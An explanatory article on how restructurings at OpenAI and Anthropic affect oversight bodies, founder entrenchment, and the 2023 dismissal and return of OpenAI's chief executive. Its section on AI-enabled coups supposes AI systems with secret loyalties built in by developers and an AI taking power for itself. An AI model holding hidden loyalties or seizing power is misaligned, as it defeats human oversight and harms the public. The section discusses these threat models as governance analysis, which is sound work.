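# Governance restructurings that weaken oversight bodies at AI developers

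## Oversight bodies at AI developers and the powers they hold

An oversight body is a board, committee, nonprofit or trust with some formal power to check a company's executives. Every corporation has a board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have added other oversight bodies to hold their fast-growing businesses to a public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors.

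These arrangements have changed considerably since 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a new company with ordinary shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, with a share structure that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

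OpenAI's *Our structure* cites the need to raise capital and attract staff as reasons for its changes. Anthropic's draft filing justified its own by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group of policy advocates that included a former OpenAI employee, objects that OpenAI removed some of the guardrails that kept it to its mission. Whether a change weakened an oversight body depends on what that body could do before and after, which is largely a question of corporate law.

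### Whom directors answer to

The board is a corporation's highest governing body. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and leaves daily management to the executives. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of loyalty (putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own) and care (informing themselves properly before they decide).

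In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of duty. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Anthropic observed in 2023 that these mechanisms push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. It argued for a further check because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Unlike customers and employees, who can bargain with the company over terms, people harmed by a misused AI system have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with.

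Several legal forms allow an organization's board to serve someone besides shareholders. They differ in whom the board serves and in who can sue if it fails to do so.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, under its *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015). A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organization, its mission and the public it exists to benefit, and they usually choose new directors themselves. The public has no vote, so the state polices the directors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

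A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, as is OpenAI Group, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. The form protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose, but it does much less for people who think directors have given up too little, because only shareholders can sue over the balance. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it acknowledged that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

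The purpose trust is the least familiar of these forms. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so its founding agreement must give someone else the right to enforce it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the purpose trust they drafted as Anthropic's outside counsel. Its agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company, which the trustees are supposed to check, and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. It does not give that right to the general public.

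OpenAI combines two of the forms, with a nonprofit on top of a PBC. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, an overlap that OpenAI says avoids "fragmented governance". The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The Foundation announced that Christiano would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties on each. Those duties are similar on safety and security, where OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

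### Share classes and committees

An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's profits with a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing classes of shares with different rights. After OpenAI promised in 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control, but before it explained how, the law professor Michael Dorff described three options in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The nonprofit could own most of the ordinary shares, which would work "at least for a while", until the company issued new shares and diluted its stake. It could own a class with extra votes per share. It could also own a class with the right to elect a majority of the board, which Dorff considered the best of the three.

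Both companies ended up with a version of Dorff's last option. The Foundation held only 26% of OpenAI Group's equity when the new structure took effect, yet its Class N shares carry the power to appoint every director. Anthropic's Trust holds a single Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the board and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, has no economic rights at all. Public investors in Anthropic buy Class A shares with one vote each. All the Class A shares together come to 49.9% of the vote on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out, because the founders' single Class F share carries the rest. (The letters mean nothing outside their own company. Anthropic has a Class N too, and it is a nearly voteless share for business partners.)

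A board committee is a group of directors that the full board assigns to a particular subject, such as audit or executive pay. The board gives the committee its authority and can ordinarily take it back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model, got its powers from a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

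### Charter, bylaws and policy

A company's rules are ranked, and a lower rule cannot override a higher one. The highest is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the company files with the state. In a Delaware company with shareholders, the board must normally propose a charter amendment and the shareholders must then approve it. The charter can also require a supermajority (a threshold above one half) or the consent of one class of shares. Bylaws come next and cover matters such as meetings, notice and vacancies. Shareholders can amend them, and so can the board if the charter allows it, as charters commonly do. Company policies rank lowest, and the board or the executives can change them without anyone else's approval.

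The rank of the document containing a promise is therefore a good guide to how long the promise will last. The "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work) before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that this promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, which it had not done. The certificate does include the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters.

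Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a new model is safe enough to release, though the SSC can step in. Anthropic's rules are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

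An oversight body's powers are harder to weaken when they are protected by a contract with an outside party, because the company cannot change the contract alone. The best example is the California memorandum, which set the terms on which the California Attorney General (2025) did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both parties. It also requires OpenAI Group to get the OpenAI Foundation's written approval before amending its corporate governance guidelines, which most boards could easily change themselves. The Safety and Security Committee has weaker protection. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

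### Five powers

A "trust" or a "safety committee" can have broad authority or almost none, so it is more useful to judge an oversight body by how much it has of five powers than by its name.

The power to appoint and remove leaders is the broadest, because its holder can affect every later decision by changing who makes it. Anthropic's Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them until a majority of the board was willing to act. That is slower than a direct vote and gives the executives time to respond.

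A body can also have the power to approve or veto particular decisions, which leaves the leaders in place. For example, OpenAI Group may not sell a material part of its assets without the Foundation's written consent. A veto like this is strong but applies only to the listed decisions, and it doesn't give the holder any means to start a better plan than the one it blocks.

Oversight bodies can make little use of their other powers if they don't know what is going on, so the power to obtain information is important. OpenAI's directors had full authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, and their public complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or when the effort would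 be clearly disproportionate to the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board, which gives them a chance to object but not a veto.

Oversight bodies also need the power to command staff and money, because their directors and trustees are mostly part-time and cannot read and understand all the information from a company with thousands of employees by themselves. The California memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the personnel, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right helps only if the Foundation uses it. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence, ten months into the new structure, that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its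 grantmaking. Such staff may exist without any public record of them.

The last power is the ability to resist changes to the body's own rules, and a body keeps the other four only as long as it has this one. Under the Trust's original 2023 agreements, the directors could not materially alter the Trust without the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could, which gave investors a way to overrule the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an untested design, and it set the required supermajority to rise as the Trust's power grew.

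How formal powers are used also depends on who holds them. Frazier described the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such companies govern themselves when the companies have to publish so little. The table below covers only formal powers, as of November 2026. It omits the founders' company that holds Anthropic's Class F share because that company belongs to Anthropic's leaders and does not act as a check on them.

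| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can formally decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Its own sitting directors | Appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors; approves or refuses a sale of the business, most new voting shares and any change to the company's mission |
| OpenAI Group board | The Foundation | Hires and dismisses the chief executive; oversees the business, subject to the Foundation's approval rights |
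| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation board | Can require safety measures and halt the release of a model |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company (2023 terms) | Elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| Anthropic board | The Trust elects four directors; a general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, elects three | Hires and dismisses the chief executive; oversees the business |
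| Safety and risk committee (Anthropic board) | The board, from among the directors | Advises the board on its subject; The Standard reports no separate power to halt a release |

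## What entrenchment means and how it differs from weaker oversight

A restructuring can weaken oversight by taking powers away from an oversight body. It can also entrench a company's leaders by making them harder to remove. The two changes are distinct and need different remedies, although critics often complain about them together.

Oversight is weakened when a change leaves an oversight body less able to learn of, block or punish what executives do. Entrenchment is a change that makes it harder for anyone else, including ordinary shareholders, to remove or overrule the current leaders. Shareholders are not an oversight body, but they can often vote leaders out. Because both terms describe changes, a founder who has held most of the votes since the company began is not an example of entrenchment in this sense, even if no one can remove them.

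### Four invented cases

A hypothetical AI developer has five directors. An independent trust elects three of them and the shareholders elect two. The founders, who run the company, have 30% of the shareholder votes, and outside investors have the rest. The board's safety committee can delay model releases and has twelve staff who test models.

Suppose the chief executive moves those twelve people to product teams. The committee can still delay a release, but it now depends on summaries from the people whose work it checks. This weakens oversight without entrenching anyone, because the trust can still replace a majority of the board and the investors can still outvote the founders for the other two seats. The loss of information also makes the leaders less likely to be dismissed, since trustees won't dismiss anyone over a problem they never hear about. But the procedure for dismissing them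 is unchanged, and giving the committee its staff back would repair the damage without changing anyone's votes.

Now suppose the staff stay where they are and the company gives its founders shares with extra votes, raising their voting power from 30% to 60%. The founders can fill both shareholder seats and block any merger or charter amendment that needs a shareholder vote. That entrenches them against the investors. The trust still elects three directors, receives the same information and can get the chief executive dismissed through the board, so no oversight body is weaker. Anthropic's listing, which left the Trust electing most of the directors, looks like this case at first sight.

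The company could weaken oversight and entrench its leadership at once by rewriting its charter so that the trust elects one director and the founders' shares elect four. The trust could then no longer punish executives by replacing the board, and only the founders could remove those executives.

A developer could also restructure without entrenching its leaders or weakening oversight. It might sell new shares with one vote each to pay for data centers, and open a foreign subsidiary because local law requires one. The founders' share of the votes falls from 30% to 27%, the trust elects the same three directors, and the safety committee keeps its staff. This change is routine because financing, growth or law explains it and the power to overrule the leaders barely changes.

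Real restructurings are harder to classify because they combine many changes, some of which may strengthen a body while others weaken it. Any test that distinguishes entrenchment from routine change therefore has to be applied to each power separately.

### Measuring entrenchment

Economists and law professors have tried to measure entrenchment by counting the rules that protect a company's leaders. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, tracked 24 such provisions at about 1,500 large American companies during the 1990s. A company got one point for each provision that restricted shareholders' rights, so a higher score meant that managers had more power relative to shareholders. The score did not reflect how strict each provision was, so a company that required a 51% vote could get the same point as one that required 100%.

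They then compared companies at the two ends of the scale, a "Democracy Portfolio" of those with five points or fewer and a "Dictatorship Portfolio" of those with fourteen or more. Someone who bought the first group and bet against the second from September 1990 to December 1999 would have earned 8.5% a year more than the shares' risk and type would predict. The companies with weak shareholder rights also had lower profits and slower sales growth than others in their industries.

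Many of the 24 provisions might have had nothing to do with this result. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, picked out six that institutional investors had regularly opposed in shareholder votes, and checked the choice in interviews with six specialists in mergers. Four of the six limit what a majority of shareholders can do:

- a staggered board, where only some of the directors face election each year, so that replacing a majority takes more than one election
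- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for charter amendments

The other two concern hostile takeovers. A poison pill makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount. A golden parachute pays executives who lose their jobs when the company changes owners.

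The more of these six provisions a company had, the lower its market value was relative to its assets. Buying shares in companies that had none, and shorting companies that had five or six, would have earned abnormal returns of about 7% a year between 1990 and 2003. The other eighteen provisions showed no such link. Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that ratings built from dozens or hundreds of governance features can mislead, because a few provisions account for most of the link with market value. A company can raise its rating by changing features that are unrelated to its market value.

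Their definition of entrenchment is slightly broader than the one above because it includes protection from "the consequences of removal" as well as from removal itself. A golden parachute offers only the first kind of protection, since it pays leaders who are dismissed but doesn't make them harder to dismiss.

### Whether entrenchment causes poor results

None of this proves that protecting managers made companies worse. Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations. Weak shareholder rights may have let managers waste money in ways that investors failed to foresee. Managers who saw bad years coming may have protected their jobs in advance. Or the provisions may have been common at companies that did badly for other reasons. They found some evidence of waste, since high-scoring companies spent more on capital projects and made more acquisitions. They found no evidence that managers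 had seen trouble coming. Other characteristics of the companies could explain up to a third of the gap in performance.

Bebchuk and colleagues made some progress on the question of causation by looking at timing. Companies with high scores in 1990 had lower valuations near the end of the period, even after the researchers controlled for their 1990 valuations. They presented this as consistent with a causal effect and said the question needed more work.

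The index became a standard tool anyway, as Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) indicates. But in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang later found that the link between governance and stock returns did not persist in 2000–2008. They attribute this to investors learning to tell good governance from bad and adjusting share prices accordingly. If so, entrenchment may still have done harm, because a badly governed company can be a reasonable investment if its shares are cheap enough.

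Errors in the data are a more serious problem. Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) checked the 24-provision index against the companies' charters and found an error rate above 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the index's link with returns.

Researchers also dispute whether the six provisions belong together. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents research that separates provisions that need shareholders' approval, such as staggered boards, from those a board can adopt alone, such as poison pills. Companies with the first kind tended to be worth more, and companies with the second kind less. One reading is that a rule protecting leaders does less harm, and may even help, when the people it binds have agreed to it. This matters for AI developers because their investors often agree to founder control in advance, while the public has no say.

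Even a perfect count of provisions would not measure informal power. According to *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), chief executives regarded as uniquely valuable have significant power over their boards, and that power does not come from formal influence over who becomes a director. Altman's return to OpenAI after his dismissal in 2023 fits this pattern.

Both indices are also an awkward fit for AI developers because they measure governance by what investors earned. A board that does its job by delaying a dangerous model may lower the share price. Gompers and colleagues left out the companies that most resemble Anthropic, those with dual-class stock (two kinds of share with different voting rights), because their arrangements varied too much to compare.

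### The case for founder control

Dual-class stock lets a founder sell most of a company's equity while keeping most of its votes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) credits Google's successful 2004 listing with showing that the market would accept this structure.

The traditional explanation for why founders want control is that it lets them take benefits for themselves at other shareholders' expense. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, offer another. A founder may sincerely believe in a strategy that outsiders can't judge, either because explaining it would reveal it to competitors or because the founder has nothing but conviction to show yet. When results are poor, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or early, so they will want the right to stop the project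 or dismiss the founder. The founder will want control to prevent them from doing either.

Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as an example. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted cars to sell, while Ford wanted to keep perfecting the design, and they eventually closed it. Investors also controlled his second company. They replaced him, renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Ford insisted on controlling his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful American companies. Goshen and Hamdani admit that this doesn't prove founders right, because Cadillac also did well. They argue that control is valuable to founders who don't intend to take more than their share, and that the law should weigh this value against investors' need for protection.

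The theory fits AI developers only in part. Goshen and Hamdani's theory concerns visions that will make money, which founder and investors share in proportion to their ownership. They treat personal satisfaction, fame and political power separately because only the founder enjoys them. Anthropic's founders justify their control by the company's mission, which would benefit the public and might cost investors money. The theory still applies to some degree, since a founder protected from investors can hold back a profitable model that seems dangerous, but can also release it over everyone's objections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that founders may pursue costly visions that increase their personal impact and expose the company to excessive risk.

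### Control without an end date

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that even if founder control is useful when a company lists, its benefits tend to shrink and its costs tend to grow. The founder's talent may fade, or the industry may change until someone else would be better. Founders also often sell shares but keep their votes, so they bear a shrinking share of the cost of their mistakes. They then have little reason to give up control, even when doing so would make the company worth more, because they would lose all the private advantages of control and receive only a small part of the gain.

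Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset, under which the extra votes would expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder voted to extend them. This would give a founder time to carry out a plan and let outsiders judge the results.

Some evidence suggests that a company's age matters. Climateer Investing's *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018) reposts a speech from that year by Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. His office found that, seven or more years after listing, dual-class companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to those with them. The few companies that gave up their dual-class shares later in life tended to gain value when they did so.

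This evidence is suggestive, but founders who agree to a sunset probably differ from founders who refuse one, which could explain some of the discount. Share prices also don't directly measure safety. The argument about time is stronger than the evidence for it, and it applies to a mission at least as well as to a business plan, because founders' values and judgment can change, and so can those of the people who inherit their shares.

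### Lawful steps that add up

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that coups in which a president suspends the constitution have become rare, while a slower process she calls executive aggrandizement has become more common. Elected leaders "weaken checks on executive power one by one", and they do so legally, through referendums, new laws or courts that their supporters already control.

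Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes. One of them let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months the government had removed more than three thousand judges. In Ecuador, 82% of voters approved Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly sent Congress home and took over its work, and by 2013 Correa's party had 73% of the seats in the legislature.

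Bermeo gives several reasons why people find this hard to resist. A change to election rules or court appointments may be too technical to provoke protests. The judges and journalists who object look like they are defending their own privileges. Bad motives are also hard to prove, because healthy democracies change such rules all the time, and sometimes the old institutions really were corrupt or unfair. Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) likewise found that gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

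A company could similarly cut a safety committee's staff to save money, replace its chair with someone who has more business experience, and shorten its review period to keep up with competitors. Each step has a reasonable explanation, and none seems worth a fight. Someone who judged only the latest step would miss how much the changes had weakened the committee overall.

Political science also has a counterpart to weakening without entrenchment. In a volume on resistance to democratic backsliding, AAPSS (2024) describes "elite collusion", in which established politicians erode democracy together without necessarily giving the executive more power.

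Entrenchment in a company differs from entrenchment in a democracy in several ways. Democracy rests on the principle that citizens have equal votes and the right to replace their rulers, so a ruler who can't be replaced has taken that right from them. Companies have no such principle. Votes come with shares, founders often start with all of them, and investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy. Courts and legislatures also have authority over a company's leaders, whereas Erdoğan could remake the courts that might have stopped him.

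In one respect, though, entrenchment can go further in a company than in a government. The political scientist Javier Corrales argues in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales* that even heavily manipulated elections can remove leaders who erode democracy. But a founder who holds most of the votes cannot lose a shareholder election.

### Why it might matter more at an AI developer

If nobody can remove the founder of an ordinary company, much of the loss from his bad decisions falls on shareholders, who could read about the share classes before they bought and can sell their shares. The harm from a badly run AI developer could fall largely on outsiders, which was Anthropic's argument for creating the Trust. This is a reason to care who can overrule an AI developer's leaders, but it doesn't show that investors should have that power.

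*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes a much stronger argument. The report examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, discusses it in AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The report focuses more on states than on share classes, but its argument extends to AI developers if one accepts four premises.

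Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that requirement. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, their refusal would no longer matter. But this depends on what people hand over to AI as well as what AI can do. An army could keep humans in command and refuse to rely on one company's systems. That would considerably slow the loss of this check on power, but governments that fear falling behind their rivals may not keep these limits. A developer could also automate its own workforce long before any army did, and would then have fewer employees who might refuse an order or report it.

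*The AI systems would obey a few leaders.* Davidson and colleagues describe systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or other leader, systems with secret loyalties built in by their developers, and powerful systems that only a few insiders can use. A commenter on the report's forum post questioned whether the leaders could count on this obedience, because people attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, which would make it very easy for a system with other goals to take power for itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the leaders would succeed, but an AI seizing power would also be a disaster, and leaders who wrongly trusted their AI might attempt a coup anyway.

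*One developer's leaders could have capabilities that nobody else can match.* Competition among developers makes this less likely, because several companies and governments with similar AI could use it to detect and resist an attempt. But AI that automates AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, though no one knows whether it would. Of the four premises, this one is the most likely to fail without anyone intervening.

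The report's link to entrenchment depends on the premise that someone with the power to remove those leaders could stop them, which is weaker than it looks. Trustees can't act on a plot they don't know about, and a secret loyalty built into an AI system might survive the dismissal of the person who put it there. An overseer who can take control of the company could also misuse that control. The report's possible coup leaders also include heads of state. A founder whom nobody can dismiss might give in to a government's demands, but might also be harder for that government to replace with someone more obedient.

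These objections change what the argument supports. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several parties. All of these depend on someone outside the leadership being able to see what is happening and refuse to go along. The power to remove executives would help enforce these measures, since executives who blocked an audit would risk their jobs. But that power would do little on its own. An oversight body that kept its votes but lost its staff and information could be as useless against a coup as one that had lost its votes.

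## The power to remove a chief executive: OpenAI's board in 2023 and 2024

A board can have the authority under its organization's rules, and the majority of directors it needs, to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. The outcome depends largely on people without a vote, because employees can quit, investors can stop investing, and the executive can start again elsewhere with both. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. It did so on the 17th and agreed to rehire him on the 21st.

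Many details of those four days emerged only in 2025 and 2026, when directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Several witnesses had a lot at stake. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who argued for dismissing Altman, still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion in May 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft, whose chief executive also testified, was a defendant.

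### The board that dismissed Altman

The nonprofit had six directors in early November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They held no equity in OpenAI that could lose value after a dismissal.

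McCauley had joined in 2018 believing that the nonprofit could resist pressure from investors, but it could do so only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She testified that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT launched, testified that the entire board had complained about not being told in advance. Zilis also questioned a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested.

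Sutskever testified that he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). It hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession, and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023 (Local News Matters, 2026), was one of the directors who left before the dismissal.

Dismissing Altman required four votes, a majority of the six-member board, and exactly four directors voted for it. One of them, Toner, had nearly lost her seat in October after publishing an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the other three could not have dismissed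 him.

At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved, and he testified that it hadn't occurred to him.

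One of these accounts concerned whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever later realized that he had only second-hand knowledge of Altman's part in it. Murati's own testimony is stronger evidence. Particle News' *OpenAI Trial* reports that she said under oath that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he regretted the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

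### How the dismissal came undone

On 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The directors said his lack of candor had hindered the board in its responsibilities, but they gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They expected Brockman to stay at the company and report to her, but he quit in protest.

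The directors told Altman little more than they told the public. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he testified that he warned them a blog post announcing the decision would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning either. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he asked directors for specifics and never got a clear answer. A fuller explanation might have exposed Murati as a main source of the evidence, just as she was taking over the company.

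Support for the decision collapsed over the weekend. Altman testified that the directors asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). McCauley and others heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives warned the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

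The directors also looked for someone else to run OpenAI. Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He also described a call about the proposal with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did, and that Toner supported it most. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner disputes this and denies arranging the call.

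Murati soon wanted Altman back, and the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed it too. By Monday 20 November he was publicly expressing regret and threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The next day, the directors agreed to rehire Altman.

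No legal rule forced the board to give in. Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining votes after Sutskever changed his mind. They could have kept refusing indefinitely, but OpenAI might have lost most of its employees, who had threatened to leave.

### Whose cooperation a dismissal needs

The board first needed a successor who was willing to keep the job. Murati looked ideal because she already led research, product and safety and had serious complaints about Altman. But she testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. The directors seem to have treated her evidence against Altman as a sign that she would support his dismissal, though an executive may agree that the boss has behaved badly and still not want to run the company without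 him.

They also needed most of the employees to stay. Sutskever had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way", which was a serious misjudgment. If one engineer leaves, a company carries on, but if hundreds seem likely to leave, those who remain risk being stuck at a failing company. Each threat to resign therefore gives other employees more reason to make one, and a public letter lets everyone see how many already have.

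Equity makes this pressure stronger. Much of OpenAI employees' pay depended on the company's value, and a pending sale, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, would have let them cash out some of their shares. The dismissal put both at risk. Moving to Microsoft would not have restored the value of shares in a collapsed OpenAI, so the threat to leave served employees best if they never had to carry it out. In the end they did not have to, and Altman told staff on his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

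The employees' financial interest does not prove that they acted for the money. Murati testified that the staff had organized the letter without Microsoft. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he signed to save the company and had not worried about his equity. Many employees probably also thought that a board that wouldn't explain itself had treated Altman unfairly. The motive made little difference to the directors, because loyalty to Altman and financial interest both led employees to demand his return. If the two had conflicted, as they do when a founder's plans threaten the value of everyone's shares, equity could have helped the board.

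By his own account, Altman had no equity in OpenAI, so he had no shareholder votes to use against the board. His power came from people who wanted to work with him or invest in what he ran.

Microsoft made the employees' threat much more credible. It had invested $13 billion and had no seat on the board, but it could offer employees jobs with enough computing power to continue the same work, which few others could. Nadella tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining a rival. He also testified that Microsoft would have kept its stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. The board had no comparable alternative, and the brief talks with Anthropic did not produce one.

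Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella described Microsoft as having outsourced much of its core AI development to OpenAI, according to GeekWire, and he thought a mass departure would be bad for both companies. Microsoft therefore had good reason to prefer Altman's return to hiring his staff. In principle, a board could use that preference to bargain by offering Microsoft a stable company under a different leader. But OpenAI's directors had no such leader to offer, and they needed to persuade Microsoft after having surprised it.

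A nonprofit board can choose to let its company be destroyed, an option a normal board would hardly consider. Sutskever recalled Toner telling the executives, in effect, that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The directors owed their duties to humanity, so if they had believed that the company was on course to build something disastrous, closing it could have been right. Sutskever said he could imagine such a case but that this wasn't it. Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument considerably, because if OpenAI had collapsed, many of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

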